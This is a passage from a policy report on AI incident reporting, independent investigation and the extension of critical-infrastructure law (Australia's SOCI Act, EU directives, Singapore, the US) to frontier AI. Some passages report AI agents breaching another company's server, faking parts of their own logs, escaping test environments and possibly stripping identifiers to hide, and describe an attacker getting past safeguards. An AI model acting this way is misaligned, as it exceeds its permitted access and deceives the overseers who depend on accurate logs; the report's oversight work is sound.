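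Under the nuclear rules, a report can come before any accident. In 2024 a power company told the commission that a structure meant to hold back radioactive material after a meltdown had not worked for eight hours, though there was no sign that a meltdown would occur. The equivalent for AI would be a report that a developer's monitoring had failed for a day, whether or not any agent misbehaved in that time.

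### Containment

The developer has to act first, because only it can stop the agent, cut off its access or withdraw the model. The Frontier Model Forum expects the developer's own technical, legal and security teams to lead the response. It recommends that they write and practise procedures in advance, and get to know the outside organisations whose help they may need.

The government mainly helps by reaching people the developer can't. In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer discovers this, blocks the criminal's access and phones the agency within six hours. It reports the attack, the measures it has taken and what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened and passes the attacker's details to the police.

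None of this requires the power to shut down a model. The agency would need that power if a developer refused to act, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would provide it. In most cases, officials who can interpret the report and know whom to call would be more useful. The Forum recommends that governments build this capacity alongside any duty to report.

Containment can also destroy evidence. A developer that wipes the machines on which an agent ran may stop the intrusion but lose the record of how it happened. According to Hoefer, the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October call on developers to preserve evidence and reconstruct what the agents did, and to strengthen controls before systems resume operation.

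### Investigation

In US aviation, the NTSB investigates why aircraft crash, but only the FAA, a separate agency, can make safety rules. Wei and Heim report that this independence makes investigations more collaborative. Airlines and manufacturers are more willing to take part because they gain access to information about the accident. Separation also helps because a regulator may prefer not to hear about failures that would reflect badly on its own work.

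AI has no equivalent. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create one, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Its investigators could examine the systems involved, bring in outside experts such as METR, and compel companies to testify and hand over documents. To protect developers, an investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only that incident. A single agency would be in charge, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

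Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has introduced a bill along these lines. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a board with subpoena powers but no regulatory role, which would have to publish its findings and recommendations. The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board would investigate major cyber incidents, including those in which AI models escape their test environments, but probably not a model that recommended wrong doses to patients. Like the other AI bills, Markey's will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

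GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This would address the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI decided what the outside experts could examine. Investigating every incident would be wasteful, so a sensible rule might require investigations only for incidents that reached systems outside the developer's control or that the developer's own monitoring did not detect.

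#### Evidence that investigators need

An investigator first has to know whose agent was responsible. The victim of an intrusion may see only traffic from rented cloud servers, and even OpenAI took four days to link the announced Hugging Face breach to its own agents. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents' actions. Agents could attach an identifier to their outgoing traffic, but an agent trying to hide could remove it. Developers would therefore also need logs that link each action to a particular agent and that the agent can't alter. METR found that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. The October practices already call for tamper-resistant logs, but nobody is required to keep such logs.

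GovAI also wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. Ortega's example is a good guide to what to include. His investigators receive the attacker's full exchanges with the model, the developer's instructions to it, its written reasoning and a record of its tool use. They also get direct access to the model and the numerical scores from which it selects its next words. They change the attacker's request piece by piece until they find which part got past the safeguards.

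Investigators need to experiment like this because, as Ortega notes, no existing tool can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output. The experiment only works if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and safeguards involved in the incident. If the developer has replaced both with an update and deleted the logs after a month, investigators might be unable to run it.

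The duty to preserve records should therefore apply at all times, not just after an incident. Otherwise, incident reporting could discourage record-keeping. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will be used in court.

### Candour and punishment

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Penalties and publicity help hold companies responsible and let customers avoid careless ones, but they also encourage companies to write as little as possible. With confidentiality and immunity, officials learn more, but a negligent company may escape the consequences.

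Aviation uses separate systems for close calls and serious accidents. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can report it in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, usually without risking punishment. If an aircraft crashes, the airline must notify the NTSB immediately, and an official investigation follows.

#### Measured effects

The evidence that confidential reporting makes flying safer is weaker than the practice's reputation suggests. The two million reports to NASA's scheme show that aviation workers trust it, and Wei and Heim also cite evidence that it reveals hazards other sources miss. But neither the number of reports nor this evidence shows how many accidents the scheme prevented.

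Accident rates can't settle this either. According to Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, the NTSB recorded about 6.6 civil aviation accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 and 4.5 in 2024. The rate fell by nearly a third, but NASA's scheme was already 35 years old in 2010, and better aircraft, training and rules may explain much of the improvement.

Some evidence from healthcare suggests that legal protection encourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. However, the survey measured only stated intentions, and physicians have an obvious interest in such protection.

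The evidence for compulsion is somewhat better because it measures outcomes. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, and data breaches differ from AI incidents, but the result suggests strict duties can change how companies behave.

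People who report problems need to see that someone acts on their reports. Confidentiality alone does not make a reporting scheme work. Some railway companies left a confidential scheme modelled on aviation's because they thought it was ineffective.

#### Safe harbours

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. A pilot is the right approach because there is so little evidence. The protection should be narrow. For example, the law might bar courts from using the report itself against the company, but still let victims who sue use the logs and emails behind it. A company that hid an incident or reported it late should get no protection.

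Aviation is an imperfect precedent for protecting AI developers that report incidents, because its scheme mainly protects individual workers, who could lose their careers over an honest mistake. A frontier developer is a large company with lawyers, and a $1 million fine would hardly threaten it. The case for protecting individual engineers who report problems is therefore stronger than the case for protecting their employers.

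### Correction and shared lessons

Finding the cause is of little use if the developer doesn't fix it. GovAI would require developers to plan their own repairs, and someone would check that they carry them out. Ortega would give the government more power. In his example, the agency discovers that the developer never tested whether its model could write fraudulent emails. It orders this developer, and every other developer with the same gap, to add the threat to its national security case. It also uses the attacker's method to create a set of tests that all developers must run before releasing a model.

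Ortega's approach deals better with flaws that several companies share. But it depends on the agency understanding the models well enough to write useful requirements, and Ortega doesn't address whether it could. GovAI's approach is more realistic for a new agency. The agency could start by checking developers' plans, then issue its own requirements once it had the expertise.

It is hard to verify that a repair has worked. A software company can often remove a security flaw with a patch, but Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment in one run out of 1,000, and that the runs are independent. If the developer makes a change that has no effect and then runs 100 tests, it has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no escapes (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). It would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95 per cent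 confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000. A final report should therefore state how many tests the developer ran, not only that the model passed.

Other developers need to hear about the problem too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that they could use such information to update their safety policies and emergency plans. The main channel is the agreement between the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Members may use the information only for safety and security purposes, which makes sharing less risky for competitors. xAI is not a member, though the Forum says it is working to include other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear, so outsiders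 can't judge how well it works.

Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would register major safety incidents and disclose them to the public. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering errors, not an existential risk from AI. Even if he is right, engineering errors are a kind of problem that other industries have reduced by investigating incidents and sharing the lessons.

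### Where the comparison with older industries fails

Ortega groups AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people. This is a good reason to take reporting seriously, but whether the same procedures will work depends more on how the systems fail and who understands them.

Aviation investigators have standard methods and categories, but Wei and Heim find that AI researchers have not yet agreed on either. Aviation accidents also happen within one industry, while a general-purpose model can fail in both hospitals and banks, so no single agency will have all the expertise needed to investigate these failures.

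Regulators would also have to respond faster to AI incidents than they did to the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which happened in 1975 and was followed by new safety rules in 1980. Frontier developers now replace their models within months, so a regulator that took five years to learn from an incident would be writing rules for models that nobody used any more. An AI regulator would have to send out provisional warnings within weeks and correct them later.

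Nuclear regulators also have more power over the companies they supervise. A US nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, so its owner cannot easily refuse an inspector, whereas frontier AI developers need no such licence.

Many AI incidents involve an attacker, and a published description of how someone defeated a model's safeguards could help others do the same. Officials therefore have to share what they learned from an incident without revealing the method. Aviation investigators rarely need to do this, because telling airlines about a faulty engine part doesn't make the part more likely to fail.

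### Where the industry disagrees

The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI both want candid disclosure and think that legal risk discourages it. They disagree more about what should be compulsory.

The Forum prefers to leave near misses to voluntary sharing, while GovAI wants mandatory reports and, for serious cases, independent investigations. The Forum's account of incident response includes outside lawyers and technical consultants, as well as government agencies in serious cases, but no independent investigator. This would leave developers largely in charge of investigating themselves. Developers know their systems best, but they also have the most to lose from an unflattering conclusion, so GovAI has the stronger case on this point.

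The dispute over deadlines is easier to resolve. Ortega wants a report within 24 hours, while the Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have analysed the causes by then. Wei and Heim suggest a phased approach, with a brief first report that the developer can amend later. The Forum's objection mostly no longer applies if developers only have to include what they already know in the first report.

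The Forum worries that reporting duties will discourage companies from warning each other. To prevent this, the duty should depend only on the event, so that telling competitors about it creates no extra obligation.

### A usable report form

Officials can compare incidents only if reports contain the same information. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out the content they consider critical for mandatory reports and argue that it should also inform voluntary and citizen reports. The form below draws on the EU's Code of Practice, Ortega's first notice and the October practices. It adds fields for attribution and preserved evidence, which would be needed to follow GovAI's recommendations.

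The developer would send the first notice within 24 hours if the danger was continuing and within 72 hours otherwise. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as under the EU's Code.

| Field | First notice | Updates | Final report | Could it be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | Company name and a contact available day and night | Any changes | Person responsible for the repairs | Company name for serious incidents; never the contact |
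| Dates | When the event began and when the developer discovered it, estimated if necessary | Corrections | Confirmed dates, including when the developer told those affected | Yes |
| Model and setting | Model version; whether it was in testing, internal use or public use | Other versions affected | Full list of affected versions | Yes |
| What happened | A few plain sentences | New facts | Full sequence of events | Yes, without methods an attacker could copy |
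| Harm | Known harm, and whether it is continuing | Revised figures | Final figures, including harm narrowly avoided | Totals, but not victims' identities |
| Containment | Steps taken and help needed | Progress | When the incident ended, and how the developer knows | Yes, once the incident is over |
| Attribution | Whether the developer's agent was responsible, and how certain this is | New evidence | Conclusion and evidence for it | Conclusion only |
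| Preserved evidence | Confirmation that the developer has saved the logs and the model version | Any gaps | Index of what investigators can examine | Gaps, but not the evidence itself |
| Causes | "Unknown" is acceptable | Current explanation | Root causes, failed safeguards and related near misses | Yes, without exploitable details |
| Repairs | Emergency changes | Plan with dates | Changes made, number of tests and results | Summary |

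The first notice about the agent that entered another company's server could fit on a page. The developer might write that the agent got in on Monday, that staff noticed on Thursday and stopped the test, and that they have kept the logs but do not yet know why it happened. This would be enough for officials to warn the other company and decide whether to investigate.

Asking for both the date an incident started and the date it was discovered would also expose slow detection, which current deadlines do not penalise. If the public final report showed that an agent had been active for 72 days before anyone noticed, customers and regulators could judge the developer's monitoring.

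Near misses should get more protection than serious incidents, as they do in aviation. But removing the company's name may not be enough. NASA's scheme can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model could easily identify its maker. Officials could publish near misses in batches, with fewer details and after some delay. They could send urgent warnings directly to the other developers.

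## How do digital-only systems differ from physical infrastructure?

Legislators wrote critical infrastructure laws for things like power stations, water mains and telephone cables, and these laws mostly aim to keep services running. A frontier model is software, which changes both what can go wrong and what a government can do about it. The contrast is limited, though, because every model runs on chips in a building.

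### Theft, silent failure and shared defects

Stealing a transformer from a substation cuts off power and alerts the owner, but when thieves copy a model's weights, the developer still has the model and its customers see no change. A rule that measured incidents by lost service would miss the theft, however valuable the weights were. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, notes that the data, computing and research behind a set of weights can cost billions of dollars.

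A law that covers models therefore needs a duty to protect the weights that applies even if the service is never interrupted. Unlike a power station, weights can also be backed up, so a developer can keep copies at several sites and a fire in one building need not destroy the model.

A power station usually stops when it fails, but a model can fail without obvious signs, like the one that recommended slightly excessive doses for four days. Americans for Responsible Innovation explains that a model's answers vary with the context and from one run to the next, so failures are hard to detect from its behaviour. A review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military found that people supervise less carefully once an automated system gives them an answer, so users may miss the failure too.

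A US statute of 2001 defines critical infrastructure by the effects of its "incapacity or destruction", but a model that gives wrong doses is arguably neither incapacitated nor destroyed. Australia's official definition, which Global Shield Australia quotes, fits AI better because it also includes infrastructure that is degraded or compromised. A regulator would still need a way to detect the problem. It could require developers to test the model every day on the same questions, with known answers, and report any serious fall in accuracy.

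Defects also spread further in digital-only systems, because a bad update reaches all of a model's users, while a broken generator affects the grid it feeds. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

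Infrastructure laws tend to deal with one asset at a time, which works better for a flood than for a faulty update that can affect many assets at once. Ten hospitals could each have a sensible backup plan, yet all rely on the same backup model. Global Shield Australia points out that the SOCI Act makes owners assess the risks to their own assets but doesn't require the government to assess risks shared across assets. It wants the Department of Home Affairs to assess these shared risks at least every three years and publish an unclassified version of the assessment.

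### Foreign supply, recovery and replacement

An Australian hospital may depend on a model that runs entirely in the United States, where most frontier developers keep most of their computers. Australian inspectors can't walk into the data centre, and the government would struggle to enforce an order to its operator. Physical infrastructure crosses borders too, but part of it is in Australia, where the law can regulate it. About 18 international undersea cable systems connect to Australia, according to the Department of Home Affairs, and each comes ashore at a landing station there. A foreign model may have no physical presence in Australia, so a law meant to cover it has to apply to the sale of the service there.

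Recovery is often easier for software. A successful attack on one of the large transformers that supply a data centre could take the centre offline for months, whereas a developer can replace a faulty update with the previous version. But this works only if the earlier version was sound. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an essay from early 2024, warns that developers often find an AI system's vulnerabilities only after expensive training, and that fixing them may mean training it again. If someone poisoned the training data two years ago, every version since may carry the flaw. Reverting also can't undo harm already done, such as wrong doses that patients have taken. An infrastructure law could still usefully require developers to keep earlier versions and practise restoring them, much as it might require a hospital to test its generator.

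How critical a model is depends largely on how hard it is to replace. A town with a single water main can't do without it. A shop that runs its customer service on a language model may be able to switch to a competitor's within a day. The same model is critical for a hospital that has tested its dosing software on it, because the hospital would have to test the software again on another model. The Department of Home Affairs' proposed criteria for satellite ground systems already include restoration times and the availability of practical substitutes, but the department has not suggested a similar test for data centres.

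### The physical site

Some of the most serious threats to AI are physical. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones in March 2026. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and even one with plenty of electricity can't serve anyone if a digger cuts its fibre links. The power grid also depends on data centres. If a cluster of large ones disconnects at the same moment, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the power supply of a whole region.

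Existing infrastructure law deals with the physical side of AI fairly well, since a data centre needs fences, flood defences and spare power like any other plant. A developer that loses a data centre may still have copies of its model weights, but it needs enough spare chips elsewhere to run them. Those chips may not be available, because demand for AI computing currently exceeds supply, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

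### Australia's customer test

Australia's SOCI Act covers 11 sectors and lists classes of asset within them, and separate rules set the thresholds. Whether a power station counts as critical depends on features of the station itself, such as its generating capacity and its connection to a wholesale market, whereas a data centre's status depends on its customers. Under section 12F of the Act, a data centre must be used "wholly or primarily" to provide services to government bodies or to the operators of other critical infrastructure, and those services must involve "business-critical data", such as personal information or data about a critical asset.

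*Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, a December 2025 submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, explains that this test made sense for cloud storage. When a bank moved its records to a rented data centre, the data centre's importance depended on the bank. A site that trains a general-purpose model has no such customer, because it mainly serves the model's developer. Banks and hospitals start using the model later, along with everyone else, and may still be a small share of the site's users once it runs the model for the public.

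The condition about data may also not be met. A site that trains or runs a model might hold little data except the model's weights, and these may fall outside the definition of business-critical data even if half the country's hospitals rely on them.

In December 2025, OpenAI and NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company, announced plans for an A$7 billion, 550-megawatt campus in Sydney. NEXTDC's chief executive called it "nation-building digital infrastructure" that would serve government, finance and defence, among others. Good Ancestors thinks the Act would probably not cover it. That seems right if the site mainly trains models, but it is less certain if the site mainly runs them, because government agencies and banks might rent most of the capacity. The companies could also volunteer to comply, but they could presumably withdraw later.

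Good Ancestors describes two scenarios to show what this gap might lead to. In one, saboteurs disable the cooling and power of a data centre in Tasmania in midsummer. The servers overheat, and within hours a frontier model goes offline. Hospitals' diagnostic tools and banks' fraud detection fail with it. The government can tell the hospitals and banks how to manage the outage, but it can't direct the data centre, because the Act's emergency powers don't extend to the site. The Act also didn't require the operator to plan for sabotage.

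In the other, a foreign group rents chips at a data centre in Sydney, trains a model for cyberattacks and uses it against Australian banks. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, traces the attacks to the data centre. The operator doesn't know which of its customers is responsible, and the government has no power under the Act to make the operator cut off the attacker.

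Extending the Act to these sites would help more in Tasmania than in Sydney. A risk management program might have led the operator there to protect its cooling system. In the Sydney case, the government could order the operator to isolate the attacker's machines, but someone would first have to identify them. Good Ancestors suggests that the Act's register of ownership and control would help. This is doubtful, because a customer who rents chips for a few months doesn't normally own or control the building. A duty to check the identity of large customers would address the problem more directly.

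### Measure 8

The Department of Home Affairs agrees that the customer test no longer works well. Operators often can't tell whether the Act applies to them, because that depends on what their customers do and whether those customers have notified them. An independent review of the Act, tabled in March 2026, also supported a closer look at possible gaps in its coverage of AI infrastructure and services.

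The department's answer is Measure 8 of its July 2026 consultation paper. A company would come under the Act if it had any one of the following:

- a shared or externally provided data centre above a certain size, with 1 megawatt of computing equipment as the starting point for discussion;
- a cloud, hosting or backup service above a certain scale in Australia, which the rules might measure by revenue, customers or volume of data;
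- official certification to host sensitive government information;
- a designation from the Minister for Home Affairs, in exceptional cases where the government depends on a provider that the other three tests miss.

The department took the 1-megawatt threshold partly from a British proposal and admits that it is low, since commercial data centres typically run from about 15 megawatts to well over 100. The threshold would cover most commercial sites in Australia but exclude small server rooms. The Sydney campus, at 550 times the threshold, would be covered regardless of who its customers were. Operators could also check whether they are covered without asking what their customers store.

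Measure 8 still leaves a gap for developers that own their data centres, because the size test is not meant to cover systems that a company uses solely for its own purposes. The Act would apply to a campus that NEXTDC built and rented to OpenAI, but it might not apply to an identical campus that OpenAI built next door and used only to train its own models. This distinction is hard to justify because the two sites would be equally attractive to a thief or a saboteur.

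It is also unclear whether selling access to a finished model counts as data processing. The test for services covers companies that process data commercially, but not ordinary software licensing. Someone who pays to send a hospital's notes to a model and get a summary back could be buying data processing or a software licence. The distinction matters most for models that run abroad, because the department would measure a foreign provider's scale by its business in Australia. If access to a model counted as data processing, the Act could apply to a developer with no Australian data centre.

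Even then, Measure 8 covers data storage and processing, and would not make the model itself a critical asset. Global Shield Australia and Good Ancestors both want a way to bring models into the Act, because a data centre operator can guard the building but cannot check whether a model hosted there was trained on poisoned data.

#### Decisions since July 2026

*SOCI in space* (2026), an article by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth dated 29 October, still describes the department's reforms as proposals, so section 12F remains the law.

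The government has started separate work on large data centres. On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory standards that would require them to put as much power into the grid as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). Under the proposals in the later consultation paper, sites below 30 megawatts would be exempt and those above 100 would have the heaviest duties. Most of these duties concern energy, water, jobs and local communities. The government also consulted on conditions for training frontier models in Australia, which might include minimum security and a duty to disclose "reportable AI incidents" to the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). Submissions closed on 9 October.

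Those conditions would go beyond Measure 8 because they would apply to the developer as well as the building. But they would depend on where the training happens, so a developer that trained its model in Texas and sold it to every hospital in Australia would apparently have nothing to disclose.

### Capacity or consequences

The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Good Ancestors reports that British rules require operators of sites above set capacity thresholds to manage risks and report incidents, whoever their customers are. The Department of Home Affairs still called the British approach "proposed" in July 2026, so some of these duties may not have applied yet.

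In 2024 Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act to add a category defined by the consequences of failure. The category, foundational digital infrastructure, covers services whose disruption would affect "a large number of businesses or organisations". Parliament then passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with numerical thresholds of at least 10 megawatts of electrical capacity or at least S$100 million in average annual revenue from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet at least one threshold, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. These data centres will need licences and will have to plan for fires, floods, power cuts and incorrect system settings. The maximum fine is S$1 million or 10 per cent of turnover in Singapore.

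The table applies each rule to two hypothetical sites, assuming both are in the country where the rule applies. One is a 550-megawatt campus that trains general-purpose models. The other is a 5-megawatt commercial data centre running a model that most hospitals and thousands of shops use.

| Rule | Main test | Large training campus | Small site that hospitals rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCI Act, section 12F (in force) | Customers and type of data | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, because of the shops |
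| Measure 8 (proposal) | 1 megawatt, or one of three other tests | Covered, unless the developer owns it and uses it only for itself | Covered |
| Australian data centre standards (proposal) | 30 megawatts of grid connection | Covered | Not covered |
| United Kingdom | Capacity | Covered | Probably covered |
| Singapore (passed October 2026) | 10 megawatts, or S$100 million in local revenue | Covered | Covered only if its revenue is high enough |

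Power capacity is easy to measure, and an operator knows from the start whether the law applies, but capacity is a poor guide to a site's importance. A site that renders films can use more power than one that handles ambulance calls. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so a threshold that covers an important service today may miss it in five years.

A test based purely on consequences measures the right thing but is hard to apply, because an operator can't easily predict how its failure would affect other businesses. Australia's customer test has the same weakness. Singapore's combination of consequences and thresholds looks better than either alone, because the consequences explain why the category exists and companies can use the thresholds to check whether they are in it. The revenue threshold also gives some weight to how much local users rely on a provider, in addition to how much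 equipment it runs.

A country could add a power to designate smaller sites whose failure would do great damage. Measure 8 includes such a power, but only for providers that serve the government, so it would not help with a half-megawatt site that the banks depended on.

### Should the United States name AI a critical sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to add an AI sector that would include frontier developers, data centres, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to users. The American Security Project would add only AI data centres.

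Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency and make its companies subject to incident reporting under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyberattacks. It would also give them access to help that is often free, including threat intelligence and incident support, CyberScoop reports.

CISA has proposed four questions for deciding whether a sector qualifies: whether its members provide a common function, whether disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave its risks unmanaged, and whether coordination would help. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers yes to all four for AI. Its main reasons are that many services depend on a small number of models and that AI faces threats other sectors don't, such as stolen model weights and poisoned training data.

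There is a strong case for coordination but a weaker one for a new sector. In 2024 the White House declined to make space systems a sector, partly because they were already part of so many others that a separate one made little sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators and AI does not. But AI is at least as widespread as satellites, so the White House's objection applies to AI too. The Mercatus Center points out that data centres already belong to the information technology sector, which makes it less clear what a new sector would add for them.

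The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected in 2024 to basing AI rules on the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials drew up the list to help agencies and companies share information, so they made it as broad as possible. It includes casinos, perfume makers and 2.1 million offices and shops, and just three of the sectors account for more than half of the US economy. A rule for "AI in critical infrastructure" could therefore cover almost everything. This criticism is aimed at rules for companies that use AI, so it has less force against a sector of AI companies. It would still apply to the broader proposal, which could extend to many suppliers of chips and software.

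Other critics doubt that the government could make good use of a new sector. ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes one who complains of Washington's habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it", at a time when CISA may be losing capacity. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects departments to fight over which of them would lead. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function. Both men still think frontier AI will eventually get critical infrastructure status in some form.

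Some supporters worry instead about overregulation. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a September commentary, argues that designation should bring resources and a focus on quick recovery without becoming a "regulatory hammer" that slows deployment. But the services on offer are mostly voluntary, so designation without obligations would do little about a developer that didn't want help.

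A simpler alternative is for CISA to add a few frontier developers and their largest data centres to existing sectors, which would avoid an argument about where the AI sector ends. CISA is already shifting its attention from whole sectors to the particular systems whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Under ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July 2026, CISA's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA would still need the staff to work with these companies.

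### When a model becomes critical

Global Shield Australia describes four stages on the way to AI becoming critical infrastructure. In December 2025 it judged that Australia was moving from the second to the third.

| Stage | Role of AI | If a major system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past | Optional but useful | Little happens |
| 2. Now | Businesses need it to compete, and people use it daily | Not specified |
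| 3. Near future | Part of how most critical infrastructure operates | Serious disruption, but alternatives exist and recovery takes days |
| 4. Medium term | As essential as electricity or telephones | Society barely functions, there are no ready alternatives, and recovery takes weeks or months |

The stages are useful for planning, but they describe AI in general, and a law has to apply to particular models or companies. A country could reach the fourth stage with five interchangeable models, none critical by itself. It could also have one indispensable model while most businesses were still at the second stage.

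Global Shield Australia suggests four indicators of whether an individual model is critical: how many people and essential services rely on it, how hard it would be to switch to another, how long recovery would take, and how much harm an outage or malfunction would do. It gives no thresholds, and the indicators can conflict. A model that schedules repairs for one electricity grid might have only 200 users but no substitute, which would give it a better claim to be critical than a popular chatbot whose ten million users could all switch to another the same day.

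Most of the available figures measure AI use but not how many users could do their jobs without it. Good Ancestors cites surveys in which half of Australians and 40 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses were adopting AI. In a 2024 survey of US government employees, 64 per cent of those in federal jobs said they used AI applications daily or several times a week.

Exercises would give better evidence. Global Shield Australia proposes that operators of Australia's most important infrastructure define the longest outage they could accept and show that they can keep operating without a key supplier. A hospital could switch off its main AI model for a day, under supervision, and record which services stopped and how long staff took to move to another model or back to paper. It should also give staff a few deliberately wrong answers in a simulation and count how many they catch, because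 an outage drill alone would miss failures that nobody notices.

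## How would an all-hazards risk assessment of a frontier developer work?

An all-hazards risk assessment of a frontier developer could follow most of the procedure used by operators of Australian power stations and European water systems. Those operators have a legal duty to assess every hazard to their service, which frontier developers as a class do not. The developer would decide which functions to protect, list the assets and people those functions depend on, and look for hazards of every kind. It would estimate each hazard's likelihood, harm and recovery time, and consider what would happen if several occurred together. It would then decide how long an interruption its customers could tolerate, choose protective measures, test them, and revise the assessment when circumstances changed.

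### Australia's risk management programs

The SOCI Act requires the companies responsible for many kinds of critical asset to keep a written risk management program. A data centre that the Act covers needs one, but the developer of a model running there does not. The baseline rules, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure (Critical infrastructure risk management program) Rules (LIN 23/006)* (2025), require each company to describe how its asset operates, identify the "material risks" to it, and minimise or eliminate them as far as is reasonably practicable. Material risks include:

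- a stoppage or major slowdown that lasts for an "unmanageable period";
- loss of access to a critical component, or deliberate or accidental manipulation of it;
- interference with essential computer or control systems;
- storing, sending or processing sensitive operational information outside Australia;
- remote access to the systems that control or monitor the asset;
- damage to the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of systems that hold business-critical data.

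The rules add duties for each hazard group. A company must identify its critical workers and check that they are suitable before giving them access to critical components. It must plan for the failure of major suppliers, and over-reliance on particular suppliers is itself a hazard under the rules. It must also test its physical security. Natural hazards include fires, floods, pandemics and space weather.

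Stronger rules commenced on 10 June 2026 for nine classes of asset in energy, communications, water and transport, but not for data centres. The law firm HWL Ebsworth calls the result a two-tier system. *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*, a factsheet from the government's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), gives existing operators until June 2027 to address the new material risks and until June 2028 to do everything else. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the amending instrument, *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program)* (2026), as no longer in force after 7 September 2026. Amending instruments often expire once they have changed the main rules, so this listing does not by itself show that the new duties have lapsed.

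According to Mellis and Masila's *SOCI Enhanced CIRMP Rules require strategic thinking* (2026), operators must now map their major suppliers and critical components, determine the "maximum acceptable outage" that a supply disruption could cause, and be able to run their critical systems for at least three months while they restore other computers. Some companies told the government they were unsure they could do this. The Department of Home Affairs kept the three-month period but gave companies 24 months to prepare, according to its *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026).

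The stronger rules also treat AI as a hazard. An electricity company must address the risks that deploying or hosting AI could impair its network and that someone could use AI to attack it. A data centre that hosts the same model has no equally explicit duty.

### The EU's two directives

The EU divides the task between two 2022 directives, which member states implement through their own laws. The CER (Critical Entities Resilience) Directive mainly covers services such as energy, transport, health and water. The NIS2 (second Network and Information Security) Directive covers cybersecurity in a wider range of organisations, including cloud companies and commercial data centres. Neither lists AI developers as a category, though a developer that also sells cloud services may come under NIS2.

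Under the CER Directive, each national government assesses the risks to essential services at least every four years and identifies the critical organisations. Each organisation then has nine months to assess its own risks, and must repeat the assessment at least every four years. The assessment must cover natural and man-made hazards, including accidents, public health emergencies and terrorism, as well as which sectors rely on the organisation and which sectors it relies on. Article 15, which Global Shield Australia cites as a model, requires these organisations to report incidents that "significantly disrupt or have the potential to significantly disrupt" essential services, so the duty extends to some near misses.

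NIS2 is more specific about protective measures. It requires an all-hazards approach to protecting computer systems and their physical surroundings, and lists ten minimum measures, including backups, crisis management, access control and the security of direct suppliers. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures, and member states must make it possible to hold those managers liable for failures.

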